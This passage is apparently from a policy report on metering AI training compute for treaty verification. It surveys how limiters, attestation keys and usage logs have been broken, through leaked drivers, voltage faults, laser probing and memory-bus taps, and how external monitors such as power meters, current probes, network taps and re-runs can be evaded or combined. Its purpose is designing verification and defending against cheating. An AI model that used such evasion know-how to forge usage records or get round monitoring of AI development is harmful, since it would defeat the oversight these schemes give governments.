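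*Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* quotes Nvidia's claim that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter. The company also said that going back to an older driver wouldn't restore the card's mining speed, according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked via beta driver*.

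The card went on sale on 25 February 2021, and the limiter had largely failed by 16 March. Smith (2021) explains in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that Nvidia had mistakenly released a driver for developers that lacked part of the limiting code. The card accepted this driver because Nvidia had signed it. Nvidia withdrew the download, but people already had copies, and the driver had no expiry date. Some of the limiter's other checks still worked, and the driver ran only on Windows, while large mining operations mostly used Linux.

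Nvidia extended the limiter to more cards that May, and miners then found ways around it that didn't depend on a leaked driver. A mining program called NBMiner recovered about 70% of full speed. NiceHash, a mining software company, later reached 100% on an RTX 3080 Ti, though PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* notes mixed results on other cards. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) dates the full unlock to May 2022, a year after the wider rollout. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reports that NiceHash also recovered 90% on cards with the third version of the limiter.

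Some miners had already been using their cards fully by mining two cryptocurrencies at once. The limiter had to recognise one kind of work, and the rest of the chip's capacity remained available. A rule that applied only to AI training would have a similar weakness, since owners could disguise training or mix it with other work. A counter of all operations doesn't need to distinguish between kinds of work, which is a good reason to keep the metering rule simple.

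The limiter also made Nvidia a target. In February 2022, a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into the company's network, stole data, and demanded that it remove the limiter. The group probably wanted publicity and money, but a state that wanted to forge usage logs would have good reason to search the same network for signing keys.

This failure only partly applies to logs, because an inspector can judge a log entry afterwards, while a limiter must respond correctly at once, on the owner's machine, with nobody else watching. If Nvidia had accidentally released logging firmware that undercounted, the inspector could have removed its hash from the approved list and rejected every entry it had signed. This would have dealt with the developer driver, provided the attestation covered the driver, but probably not with NBMiner and NiceHash, which were ordinary programs running on top of Nvidia's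 signed software.

Miners also had no need for secrecy. They could use a public tool even if Nvidia read about it in the news, because Nvidia had no practical way to penalise them. An inspector could study any public tool for falsifying logs, so serious cheating would need a private exploit, which costs more to develop and which fewer people would have. On the other hand, a developer or a government hiding a frontier training run would have far more at stake than the miners did. Smith put the profit from an unrestricted RTX 3060 at about $5 a day.

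### What the record can predict

The table can't give a failure rate or show that all security processors fail, because it includes only processors that somebody broke and then wrote about. It leaves out the ones that resisted attack and the ones that nobody seriously tested.

It's also misleading in the other direction, because a processor may be broken before anyone discloses the flaw. Intel learned of its boot ROM flaw from a partner and published an advisory in May 2019, and Positive Technologies later found the flaw independently, according to SecurityWeek. In September 2017, about six months before CTS published its findings, Cfir Cohen of Google found a problem similar to one of the CTS flaws. When separate teams find the same or similar errors within a year or so, a government laboratory may well have found them too, and it would have had no reason to publish.

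For the same reason, the Xbox One's 12 years without a break should be interpreted cautiously. Kotaku notes that the rival PlayStation 4 had been hacked by 2016 and outsold the Xbox One by two to one. More people had reason to attack the PlayStation. Weak demand for a break may partly explain why the Xbox One lasted so long, but it seems unlikely to be the full explanation, given how hard the eventual attack was. Semiconductor Engineering reports that Gaasedelen's experiments involved between about 100,000 and several million restarts.

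Future chips may well be more secure. Intel, Nvidia and AMD each removed the weakness from later hardware, and a designer starting now can read about all of these weaknesses. Most of the firmware errors were in large programs with many functions. The record therefore probably overstates the risk for a small dedicated logger, but it seems a fair guide to the risk of logging in the GSP.

Most of the people in this record were researchers who worked on a few machines and published what they found. The owner of a metered cluster may have far greater resources and wants to keep any success quiet. An owner who finds a software flaw that needs only administrator rights, as the AMD flaws of 2018 did, can also exploit it on all 10,000 chips without touching the hardware.

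In four of the table's seven cases, disclosure came within about three years of release, the assumed working life of an AI chip. For the reasons above, that fraction isn't a probability, but it is enough reason for a metering scheme to plan for at least one serious firmware flaw during the life of each generation. A boot ROM flaw is less likely in a small, well-reviewed design, but the scheme also needs a way to handle one, because the flaw would last until the chips were retired.

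### Designing for repair

The boot ROM should do as little as possible. The Tegra's flaw was in a USB recovery function in its boot ROM, while the Xbox One's boot ROM was small and lasted four times as long. This single comparison is weak evidence, especially as Intel's boot ROM failed for a reason unrelated to its size. Intel's mistake suggests that every hardware protection should also be on when the chip leaves reset, so that code has to open access deliberately and doesn't have to close it before an attacker can use it. On a metering chip, this would apply to the firewall around the counters as well as to the security processor's memory.

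Buhren and colleagues acknowledge that their version-dependent keys make the boot ROM more complex by requiring an extra calculation, but they argue that this is manageable because the PSP already has hardware for the cryptography. The extra calculation seems worthwhile because, without it, one firmware flaw could compromise attestation for the rest of the chip's life.

Rollback protection has to be on in every chip without the server manufacturer having to enable it. Even then, it works only after the chip has installed something newer, so an owner could avoid it by never updating, just as a miner could stay on the developer driver indefinitely. The inspector therefore needs a deadline. A treaty might allow 14 days to install a security update, after which the inspector would count any chip still on the old version as having run at full speed. In the hypothetical cluster, each day past the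 deadline would add 8.64 × 10²³ operations to the total instead of the 3.46 × 10²³ that the chips actually perform. This would give honest owners a strong reason to update promptly and remove any benefit to dishonest owners from waiting.

Each chip should have its own key, and there should be no shared key like Intel's, which unlocked a whole generation of chips. The inspector should also accept each key only for the chip it belongs to. In AMD's original design, a key from any genuine processor was enough to attack customers on other machines, because the protocol for moving a virtual machine checked only that the destination was genuine. If an inspector has a list of all 10,000 chips, a key stolen from chip 4,127 can forge only that chip's log.

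If attackers stole attestation keys through a firmware flaw, Intel could revoke the old keys and send new ones that only the corrected firmware could decrypt. This worked because the boot ROM derived the decryption secret from the firmware's security version. Intel acknowledges that the procedure is no longer secure if an attacker has compromised the boot ROM, whose flaws are permanent, because the attacker can then derive the secret for any version.

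Inspectors also have to recover the log's lost history after a repair. A counter fixed in hardware would supply the true total once the logger was repaired. But if the count was kept in firmware, inspectors could repair the chip and still not know what it did in the preceding months, and honest owners couldn't defend their logs. The parties should agree in advance which entries become doubtful when someone discloses a flaw, and what other evidence an owner can offer in their place.

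A metering chip could also allow repairs to a flawed boot ROM by leaving its patch fuses open. The Tegra's fuses could have corrected every console if they had still been open. But open fuses could also be used to replace the boot ROM code, which nothing else checks, so the chip could require each patch to be signed by the manufacturer and by every government that relies on the log. The code that checks those signatures would have to be in the boot ROM and free of flaws. If it wasn't, the owner would have to replace the chips, or the inspector would have to stop relying on the chips' signatures and measure the cluster from outside.

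## What can an owner do with physical access to the chip?

A voltage fault finally broke the Xbox One without relying on a programming error, because even correct code can go wrong when the chip runs outside its electrical limits. The owner of a metered cluster controls the power supply, can remove the heatsink and has spare chips to practise on. With better equipment, the owner might also read secrets directly from the silicon.

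An owner with physical access can attack the counter, the logging processor or the signing key. Altering the counter falsifies the log of one chip, but stealing the key lets the owner sign log entries on any computer. In a badly designed scheme, the same key might work for every chip in the cluster.

### How faults disturb a processor

In each clock cycle, signals pass through a chain of transistors and must settle before storage cells capture the result. A brief drop in the supply voltage slows the transistors, so a cell may capture an old or half-finished value. A shortened clock cycle has the same effect because it ends before the signals settle. An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil above the chip induces currents in the circuits. A laser can switch individual transistors by freeing electric charge in the silicon. Voltage and clock faults disturb a large part of the chip at once,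 while a laser can affect just a few cells.

The processor may then skip an instruction or get a comparison wrong. If it skips the instruction that rejects unsigned firmware, it runs the attacker's code.

Most attempts to cause a fault fail, but this hardly protects the chip if the attacker can keep trying. Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, note that a fault with a 1% success rate can be better for the attacker than one with a 10% rate if it can be repeated much faster. At 200 attempts a second, the 1% fault succeeds about twice a second, while the 10% fault at three attempts a second succeeds only about once every three seconds.

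In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used electromagnetic pulses to corrupt memory traffic on two Nvidia Jetsons, which are small computers with built-in GPUs. They removed only the heatsink first. Nobody appears to have published a similar attack on an H100 or its successors.

An owner can cause some memory faults with software alone. In a Rowhammer attack, software reads one row of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. *BlockJack* (2026) lists several recent Rowhammer attacks on GPUs, including one on a GPU with error-correcting memory. The first, GPUHammer, targeted GDDR6, which the H100 doesn't use, so it's unclear how far the results apply to the H100. Still, a logger shouldn't keep its running total in the GPU's main memory.

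### Reading signals from the silicon

In microprobing, an attacker opens the package and touches fine needles to the chip's wires to read or change their signals. Most wires lie beneath other layers of metal. The attacker therefore usually has to cut down to them with a focused ion beam, a tool chip makers use to repair prototypes, and a mistake can destroy the chip.

Optical probing doesn't require contact. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so a laser can reach the transistors through the back of the chip, and the reflected light changes slightly with the transistors' voltage. Many large chips use flip-chip packages, in which the back of the chip faces the heatsink. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) notes that with these packages the attacker doesn't have to polish the silicon first.

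Shahin Tajik and colleagues used this method in 2017 on the Kintex-7, an FPGA that decrypts its own configuration file. According to *The Unpatchable Silicon* (2021), they located the internal wires that carried the decrypted file. The equivalent on a metering chip would be reading a secret as it moves from storage to the signing circuit.

Krachenfels, Dietz and colleagues (2020) report in *Evaluation of Low-Cost Thermal Laser Stimulation for Data Extraction and Key Readout* that the microscopes for this kind of work cost $500,000 to $1 million. They adapted a cheaper laser station for a related method, which heats tiny spots on the chip and measures how its current changes. They used it to read a decryption key from an FPGA made with 20-nanometre technology.

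A laser scan can read stored data only if the data doesn't change during the scan, but secure chips often erase their secrets when someone stops the clock. Mitard, Monfared and colleagues (2025), in *Chypnosis*, avoided this erasure by lowering the supply voltage very quickly. The circuits stopped switching before the chip's sensors could respond, but the memory cells kept their contents, and the researchers then read secret bits from them.

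The experiment used 28-nanometre FPGAs and infrared light with a wavelength of 1,300 nanometres. The H100's transistors are much more densely packed, so a laser spot at that wavelength would cover many of them at once. This should make optical probing considerably harder, though it doesn't rule it out.

### Attacks on the counter

A laser could change the counter directly. *TRANSPOSE* (2024) distinguishes faults that force a stored bit to 0, faults that force it to 1 and faults that flip it. An owner who wants a lower total would force some of the 1s to 0.

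In the fixed counter sketched earlier, each of the 132 compute blocks records about 6.4 × 10¹³ events a day when the chip runs at 40% of its peak. Clearing the bit worth 2⁴⁵ events would remove 3.5 × 10¹³ events, or 55% of that block's work for the day. Clearing a higher bit would make the running total lower than the day before, and the inspector would notice. To understate the whole chip's work by 5%, the owner would have to clear the 2⁴⁵ bit in 12 blocks every day. Doing this to 10,000 chips for 30 days would take 3.6 million successful laser shots while the chips are training a model.

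A permanent alteration would be less work. If the owner cut the wire that increments the counter in seven of the 132 blocks, the total would be 5.3% too low from then on, but doing this across the cluster would still take 70,000 precise cuts.

Voltage, clock and electromagnetic faults would disturb the chip's arithmetic as well as the counter, and injecting enough of them to hide 5% of the work would probably ruin the training run.

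The saved copy of the total may be a better target than the register. In *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) studied a program on AMD's PSP that stores disk-encryption keys and other secrets in encrypted form on an ordinary flash chip outside the CPU. They used a voltage fault to extract a secret unique to the CPU, and from it derived the keys that encrypt and authenticate this data. They could then read all of the data, and they unlocked a disk that Microsoft's BitLocker had encrypted without a PIN. An attacker would need the machine for two to three hours, and afterwards would only have to read the flash chip again.

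If a logger backed up its total in this way, an owner with the secret could write a lower total to the flash chip, and the logger would accept it after the next restart. The total should therefore stay on the accelerator chip. If that isn't possible, the fuses suggested earlier would at least limit how far the owner could lower the total.

### Attacks on the logging processor

*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren et al., 2021) describes an attack on the Platform Security Processor (PSP) in three generations of AMD's Epyc server processors, using a $30 microcontroller and a $12 flash programmer. When the PSP starts, its boot ROM checks the public key that will verify all later firmware. The researchers disturbed the supply voltage during this check, which sometimes made the boot ROM accept their own key. The PSP then ran any firmware they had signed with that key.

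With the best settings, between 0.13% and 0.20% of attempts succeeded. Each attempt took about three seconds, and the average wait for a success was 13.5 minutes on the oldest processor generation and 46.5 minutes on the newest. Preparing a machine with the newest processor took less than four hours. The microcontroller is small enough to stay inside the server, where it could repeat the attack at every start-up.

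Bittner and colleagues found a similar weakness in the Tegra X2, an Nvidia chip for cars and other machines. The chip contains a hidden boot loader that Nvidia uses for testing and disables with fuses before sale. The researchers re-enabled it with a voltage fault, using cheap, readily available equipment. They could then run code with the highest privileges, and they extracted the boot ROM's contents and the keys that decrypt later firmware. Nvidia reproduced the attack and confirmed that earlier chips were vulnerable too, but said that all newer Tegra chips have countermeasures. A metering chip should leave out such test functions, or at least use more than one fuse to disable them.

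With DICE, a fault like the one in the AMD processors would not be enough, because the inspector would see that the false firmware had an unknown hash. The owner would need another fault, such as one that stopped the chip from locking away its device secret. This is a realistic possibility. Bittner and colleagues report that hackers used voltage faults on the older Tegra X1 to skip the instruction that hides the boot ROM from later code.

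### Attacks on the signing key

Once Buhren and Krachenfels could run their own code on the PSP, they extracted the secrets behind its attestation keys. As proof, they signed their paper's title and published the signatures, which anyone can check against AMD's public keys.

AMD had introduced version-dependent keys by then, but they didn't help because the boot ROM read the version number from the firmware itself. The researchers gave their firmware the highest possible number, 255, and the resulting secrets let them derive the keys for every version. No update can repair this on existing chips. Buhren and Krachenfels concluded that customers could no longer rely on attestation from any of the three generations.

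In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) obtained a signing key without disturbing the processor. They placed a device between a server's memory module and its socket to record the traffic. The CPU encrypts this traffic, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. They worked out the key by matching repeated patterns in the traffic from a single signature. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000.

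Researchers extracted a key from an Intel server whose attestation status was fully up to date, and they could use it to sign false reports on any computer. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newer Zen 5 processors.

The researchers could use the forged Intel reports to present a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, while their own GPU work ran without protection. They did not extract a key from an Nvidia GPU. The GPU's signature was valid, and only the claim that the GPU belonged to their machine was false. Someone inspecting a usage log would face the same problem if the logging program ran in a protected environment on the host CPU. If the GPU counted and signed its own work, a stolen CPU key would not let the owner change the count.

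The recording device wouldn't fit an H100, which has its memory inside the GPU package and no socket to tap. But Gu and colleagues explain that data in this memory has to be in plain text for the GPU to work with it, so anyone who reached the memory's wires wouldn't have to break any encryption. The main management firmware is also stored in this memory, which is another reason to give the logger its own memory on the chip.

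AMD doesn't plan to fix the problem because it considers physical attacks out of scope, according to its bulletin *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel (2025) takes the same position. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, a microcode update can't change how existing CPUs encrypt memory. Some services have responded by accepting only CPUs in data centres they trust. An inspector can't do this because the suspect owns the data centre.

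### Nvidia's threat model

Nvidia's threat model for confidential computing covers some physical access, such as tapping the traffic between the CPU and the GPU or taking the GPU out of the server. But it excludes decapsulation (opening the chip package) and probing. Gu and colleagues explain that modern packages are dense and multi-layered, and that such an attack would probably destroy the chip. They don't mention voltage or electromagnetic faults by name, but Monfared and colleagues describe advanced physical attacks in general as out of scope.

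The exclusion makes sense for cloud computing, because a dishonest provider would have to attack the particular GPU that held a customer's data and would lose the data if the chip broke. In a metering scheme, the owner can practise on other chips of the same model. If nine out of ten attempts destroyed the chip, the owner would lose nine chips on average before succeeding, or 0.09% of the hypothetical cluster.

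If an owner destroys a chip to extract its own key, the key is no use to them, because the chip can no longer do any work they would want to hide. Destructive attacks are useful mainly for learning how to attack the next chip without breaking it, and for extracting secrets that other chips share.

### One key or ten thousand

Someone who steals a chip's key can forge only that chip's log if each chip has its own secret and the inspector accepts each key only for the chip it belongs to. Otherwise, the thief may be able to forge logs for many chips.

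A processor that signs on behalf of other chips creates a similar risk. If one processor signed for every eight GPUs, the hypothetical cluster would have 1,250 keys to protect. If one processor signed the total for the whole cluster, an owner who stole its key could forge that total.

How much work cheating takes depends heavily on this choice. Buhren and Krachenfels needed just under five hours for the newest AMD processor, including preparation and the average wait. The table assumes that extracting a GPU key also takes five hours, which is only a guess and may be far too low. It shows how many keys the owner would need to bring the logged total for the hypothetical run down to 10²⁵ operations, and how long extracting them would take with ten workbenches running day and night.

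| What the forged entries show | Keys needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No work on the attacked chips | 355 | 7 days |
| 30% of peak instead of 40% | 1,420 | 30 days |
| 38% of peak instead of 40% | 7,100 | 148 days |
| Any of these, if one secret works for all chips | 1 | 5 hours on one workbench |

An owner who wants less conspicuous false entries has to attack more chips, but could reuse the keys for the rest of the chips' lives, which might cover dozens of training runs. Ansari's view that laboratory attacks don't scale to thousands of chips may therefore be too optimistic for cheap, automated voltage faults, though it is more convincing for optical probing. If each chip took two weeks under a microscope, ten microscopes costing $5–10 million would need about 16 months to probe 355 chips.

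### Countermeasures and their limits

The chip could store each total twice, in different places, with every bit inverted in the second copy. To lower the total, an owner using a laser would have to force 1s to 0 in one copy and make the opposite changes in the other. Two sets of the registers sketched earlier would take up less than 0.01% of an H100's transistors. The boot ROM can also perform each important check twice, at unpredictable times. This makes a successful fault much rarer, but researchers have defeated boot loaders with several faults in a row, and neither defense helps once the owner has the signing key.

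Sensors can detect a disturbance and shut down the chip or erase its secrets. Buhren and Krachenfels think a design patented by Nvidia is promising. It uses circuits with separate power supplies that monitor each other's voltage. They caution that some voltage faults may still escape detection, and that an attacker could switch to electromagnetic pulses. Mitard and colleagues defeated both clock and voltage sensors, though only on FPGAs.

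Sensors also raise false alarms. *Writing a Good Security Paper for ISSCC (2025)* warns that these can make a chip unreliable, and that an attacker may set off the sensors deliberately. If each chip in the hypothetical cluster had one false alarm every ten years, the inspector would receive about 82 a month. An owner could hide real attacks among them or blame them for gaps in the log.

If the key stays inside the chip package, an owner can't read it by tapping the circuit board, and a physically unclonable function also protects it while the power is off. But the key must still be in the chip's registers while the chip signs an entry, and optical probing could read it there. If the chip signs only once a day and erases the key afterwards, an attacker has fewer chances to read it.

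An enclosure can protect everything inside it. Petrie and Aarne distinguish tamper-evident enclosures, which show that someone has opened them, from tamper-responding ones, which permanently disable the accelerator before the attacker can reach its secrets. They think tamper evidence is enough to verify past use, because an owner couldn't open many enclosures unnoticed. Guarantees about future use require a tamper response, since an owner who no longer cares about discovery could otherwise break the seal. False alarms then become much more expensive, because each one destroys an accelerator. At the rate above, nearly 1,000 of the 10,000 accelerators would be lost each year.

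The enclosure would have to cover the voltage regulators as well as the chip, or the owner could disturb the power supply from the circuit board. Buhren and Krachenfels say that encrypting the commands to the regulator wouldn't be enough, because an attacker could replace the regulator. The enclosure also has to let heat out and allow repairs. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level support.

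A tamper-evident seal helps only if someone inspects it. If an owner had opened 355 of the 10,000 enclosures, an inspector who checked 100 at random would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one. The inspector could also connect directly to the chips in the sample and compare their fixed counters with the log. A stolen key doesn't change a chip's counter, so a forged log would show less work than the counter does. Chips that the owner reported as broken or missing would have to count as fully used, because otherwise the owner could hide their use by destroying them.

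These checks assume that the owner had to attack many chips in the cluster. If a single shared secret were enough, the owner could extract it from a spare that was never installed, and every seal in the cluster would be intact. The inspector would then have to rely on the counters.

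## Can false readings be caught from outside the chip?

An owner who has stolen a chip's signing key can put any number in that chip's log. But the chip still draws electricity, exchanges data with its neighbours and takes time to do arithmetic, and an inspector can observe all of this without relying on the logging firmware.

How much the observations help depends on how the owner falsified the log. In the hypothetical cluster, which actually ran at 40% of its peak, the owner could make 355 chips log no work, make every chip log only half its work, or make every chip log 5% too little. The owner could also log the right totals but describe training as something else.

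### Electricity metering

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalent chips draws about 10 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). That is 1,000 watts per chip, including its share of everything else in the building. Suppose the hypothetical cluster draws this much at 40% of its peak, that 3 megawatts stay the same however hard the chips work, and that the other 7 rise and fall with the number of operations. The inspector can then calculate what the meter should show if the log is true:

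38% of peak: 3 + 7 × (38 ÷ 40) = 9.65 megawatts

20% of peak: 3 + 7 × (20 ÷ 40) = 6.5 megawatts

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a meter error of ±5%, the tolerance Nvidia documented for power readings on some older GPUs. A true draw of 10 megawatts could then appear as anything from 9.5 to 10.5. A log that gives 38% is consistent with such a reading, while one that gives 20% is far too low. The 3-megawatt share is a guess, but even if all the power depended on the work, a 5% understatement would change the expected figure by only 5%. The inspector would also miss the 355 silent chips without a separate meter for each rack.

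A better meter could register the missing 3.5%. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a simulation study, assumes random noise of 4 watts against a peak of 850, and noise of this kind averages out over a month. But the inspector wouldn't know whether hidden work had caused the difference, because the energy a chip uses per operation isn't fixed. Transistors use much of their energy when they switch, so the energy per operation depends on which numbers the chip multiplies and in what format. On an A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation for 16-bit matrix multiplication.

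They then calculated how much hidden work even a perfect meter could miss. The owner runs the declared work as cheaply as possible and spends the saved energy on hidden work. The energy limit is

hidden operations = (declared operations × range of energy per operation + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation.

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. With the A100's figures, the hidden work in the worst case is 1.16 times everything the GPU could have done in the declared format. This can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use 8-bit numbers, which the A100 processes twice as fast. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every quantity takes the best value for the owner at once, and it treats the hidden work as if it multiplied only zeros. A schedule the researchers constructed hides at least 0.41 times what the GPU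 could have done in the declared format.

If the inspector can also re-run the declared work and observe the chip's operating conditions, the bound falls to 0.059 in the most restricted case. On the same scale, logging half the work hides 0.20 of the hypothetical cluster's capacity, and logging 5% too little hides 0.02. If the A100's figures carried over to that cluster, a determined owner might get the halved log past an inspector who had only a meter. With the extra restrictions, the inspector would catch the halved log, but the 5% understatement would still pass easily. The A100 figures come from a small test in which the researchers read the energy from the GPU's built-in sensor, which an inspector couldn't trust.

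A meter also can't show that the declared work took place. The owner could declare a large job, skip it and use the electricity for training.

### Recognising work from its electric current

Fast changes in the current reveal more about the kind of work a GPU is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around a supply cable of one H200, a successor to the H100, and recorded 23.4 hours of current readings. Software learned what the current looked like when the GPU was idle or running a trained model, and flagged anything else.

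It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training briefly alternated with the declared work. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. This is a useful start, because Ansari noted in April 2026 that nobody had published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power. But if the rate held for 10,000 probes, the inspector would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

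This check could expose a busy chip that logs no work, or training that the owner describes as something else. It would probably miss a declared training job that did 5% more work than the log showed, because the software analyzes only the pattern of the current, not its size.

The inspector also has to record the declared work on the owner's chips to calibrate the monitor, and the owner can spoil that recording by slipping in some training. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of calibration data, the monitor stopped detecting the best-hidden training run and raised no extra alarms that would have revealed the problem. An inspector would have to supervise the recording and later test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work. The experiment used one small model and did not adapt the disguises to the monitor.

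### Network monitoring

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange results. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues propose recording a random sample of this traffic with network taps that both sides have vetted.

In a common form of parallel training, the chips combine their updates to the model at the end of each step, so the inspector might be able to count the steps with a continuous tap. Suppose the hypothetical run took 100,000 steps of 1.04 × 10²⁰ operations each. A log that was 5% too low would account for only 95,000 of them. Because the inspector can count steps exactly, this method might catch an understatement that an electricity meter would miss. It would also expose 355 chips that joined in every exchange but logged nothing.

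The inspector would have to know how many operations each step took. If every chip processed 5% more text per step, the updates would stay the same size, so the owner could log the old number of operations undetected. Taps between servers, like an interlock on the network card, miss data exchanged between GPUs in the same server. To cover those connections, manufacturers would have to redesign hardware that is often proprietary or in the same package as the chip. Taps also work only if the traffic is unencrypted or the inspector has the key.

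### Re-running sampled work

The inspector can find out how many operations a training step takes by repeating some steps. Developers regularly save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. The inspector picks two consecutive checkpoints at random, repeats the training between them on trusted computers with the declared data and code, and compares the result with the second checkpoint. Repeating 0.1% of the hypothetical run would take 100 similar chips about three days.

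The inspector can count the operations in the re-run and compare them with the log for the same steps. This would expose a wrong conversion factor or a 5% understatement, even if every chip had the same error, as long as the owner had declared the whole run. If the owner had declared less text per step than the chips processed, the re-run would produce different updates from the original run, and the inspector could detect the mismatch if a tap had recorded the original updates.

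An honest re-run may not match exactly, since results can vary with the type of chip and even between runs on the same chip. Baker and colleagues report that in some training experiments this variation was small compared with the signs of cheating. They also describe several ways to deceive the inspector:

- The owner can "glue" together records from different training runs. Random samples would probably miss the join, so the inspector should also run a cheap test on every segment, such as looking for abrupt jumps in the model's weights.
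- The owner can claim to have done the same job more often than it really did. The inspector can look for near-duplicates.
- The owner can submit code with useless calculations that the chips never performed. This seems to be the hardest of the three to detect.

The last two would give the owner an innocent explanation for electricity that went into hidden training.

### Timed challenges to the chip

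An inspector can send a chip a calculation and time the answer, on the theory that a secretly busy chip will answer late. Monfared and colleagues tested four such challenges on Nvidia's T4, a small older GPU, and on the H100. They designed the challenges for the hardest case, in which the inspector trusts neither the host nor the GPU.

- Proof-of-work: the GPU searches for an input whose hash is below a target. The search takes many attempts, but the inspector can check the answer with one. The T4 took longer when it was also running a language model, and a larger model caused a longer delay.
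- Sequential delay: the GPU squares a large number again and again. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors can't speed up the chain. The T4 ran 256 chains side by side, and the times varied much less than with proof-of-work. This challenge mainly detects competition for the general-purpose units.
- Matrix multiplication: the H100 multiplies matrices of 32,768 × 32,768 numbers until the hash of a result is below a target. Larger language models again caused longer delays, this time through competition for the matrix units. To check a claimed product C = AB cheaply, the inspector picks a random list of numbers r and compares A(Br) with Cr. With exact arithmetic, five such comparisons would let a wrong product through at most once in 32 times.
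- Memory residency: the inspector stores 60 gigabytes of random data in the H100's memory and, at unpredictable times, requests a hash that depends on it. When the data was in the server's memory instead, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. A language model with 72 billion parameters pushed out part of the data and caused a visible delay.

The researchers measured the overhead for ten minutes while a language model was running. The first three challenges ran continuously, noticeably raised power use and took up GPU memory. The proof-of-work and sequential challenges also clearly slowed the model. The memory test hardly affected power or speed, but it has to occupy most of the GPU's memory to work. It would therefore suit chips that the owner reports as idle better than chips in a declared training run.

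An inspector could use a challenge to catch a chip that was training while its log showed no work, but would struggle to tell 40% of peak from 38%. If puzzles used the capacity left over, they would take about 3% longer on the busier chip. Proof-of-work times depend so much on luck that the inspector would need roughly 8,000 answers from each chip to see this difference clearly, with everything else held constant.

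The owner could also pause the hidden work during a challenge or have another chip answer. Monfared and colleagues use tiny rounding differences to identify the model of GPU, but these can't distinguish two GPUs of the same model. They accept this limitation, but it matters more when the owner has 10,000 identical chips. The inspector could challenge all the declared chips at once, so that the owner could substitute only undeclared spares.

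Monfared and colleagues present the measurements as "heuristic indicators of usage, not as proofs". They set no formal threshold for suspicion and give no rates of false alarms or missed cheating.

### Comparing chips in the same job

The easiest check uses only the logs. Chips with the same role in a training job do almost the same amount of work, so their totals should nearly match. The 355 silent chips would stand out immediately, and a chip that logged 38% while others in the same role logged 40% probably would too. Chips with different roles can have different totals without any false readings, so the inspector has to know how the developer divided up the job.

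To pass this check, the owner has to falsify every log by about the same proportion. Extracting all 10,000 keys at the rate assumed earlier would take about 208 days, but a flaw in the shared firmware could let the owner falsify the logs without extracting the keys. The comparison would not detect this, nor would it detect an accidental error in a conversion factor.

The table gives a rough judgement of which false logs each check would expose.

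| Check | 355 chips log nothing | Every chip logs half | Every chip logs 5% too little | Owner misdescribes training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One electricity meter for the site | No | Yes, unless the owner manipulates the energy per operation | No | No |
| Current probe on each chip | Yes | Probably not | No | Yes, with a clean reference recording |
| Network taps | Yes | Probably | Perhaps, by counting steps | Probably |
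| Re-running a sample | If the owner declares the whole run | If the owner declares the whole run | If the owner declares the whole run | Probably |
| Timed challenges | Probably | Perhaps | No | No |
| Comparing chips | Yes | No | No | No |

### When are the checks independent?

Baker and colleagues combine such checks into six layers: security features on the chip, network taps, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They call the layers "largely independent" and argue that each could eventually verify compliance on its own. But they warn that owners could probably get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

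One layer can catch fraud that another misses. Sensors estimate how much work the chips did, and re-running a sample of the declared jobs tests whether they were real. The sensors also limit how much undeclared computing an owner can use to fabricate records that would pass the re-runs. If both checks fail, a member of staff may still report the fraud. AI projects can involve hundreds of people (OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff), but an owner could restrict the secret to a small, carefully vetted group, and automation may reduce the number of people involved.

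Using several checks helps much more if they fail independently. Suppose three checks would each miss a certain fraud 20% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. If the same trick defeats all three, they all miss it 20% of the time, which is no better than using one check.

The outside checks could fail together for several reasons. The power calculation, the current probe and the re-runs all start from the owner's description of the work, so one well-constructed lie might mislead all three. If the power readings come from the GPU's own sensor, they pass through the same driver as the log, and the owner can alter both there. The inspector's re-runs may also use the same model of GPU and so share a flaw that the manufacturer built in. Baker and colleagues suggest repeating some of the work on different hardware for this reason. Meters and taps in the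 same building may depend on the same guards, seals and cameras.

Checks that fail independently can still all be too imprecise. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that off-chip checks best suit rules under which a small amount of undeclared computing does little harm. If every check tolerates a 5% error, an owner can understate the hypothetical run by 3.6%, which brings it down to the threshold, and still pass them all. For a run this close to the threshold, the inspector would gain more from one exact method, such as counting steps and re-running some of them, than from another approximate one.

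## How could rival governments check the logging firmware?

External checks can expose large falsehoods, but for a run close to the threshold, rival governments would still depend on the log. Suppose an American company owns the hypothetical cluster and China inspects it. The Chinese inspector needs to know that the logged total is true, while the American owner needs to know that the logger sends out only that total and that nobody in Beijing can use it to switch off the chips. Neither side will trust the other's assurances, and the Chinese side won't trust Nvidia's either.

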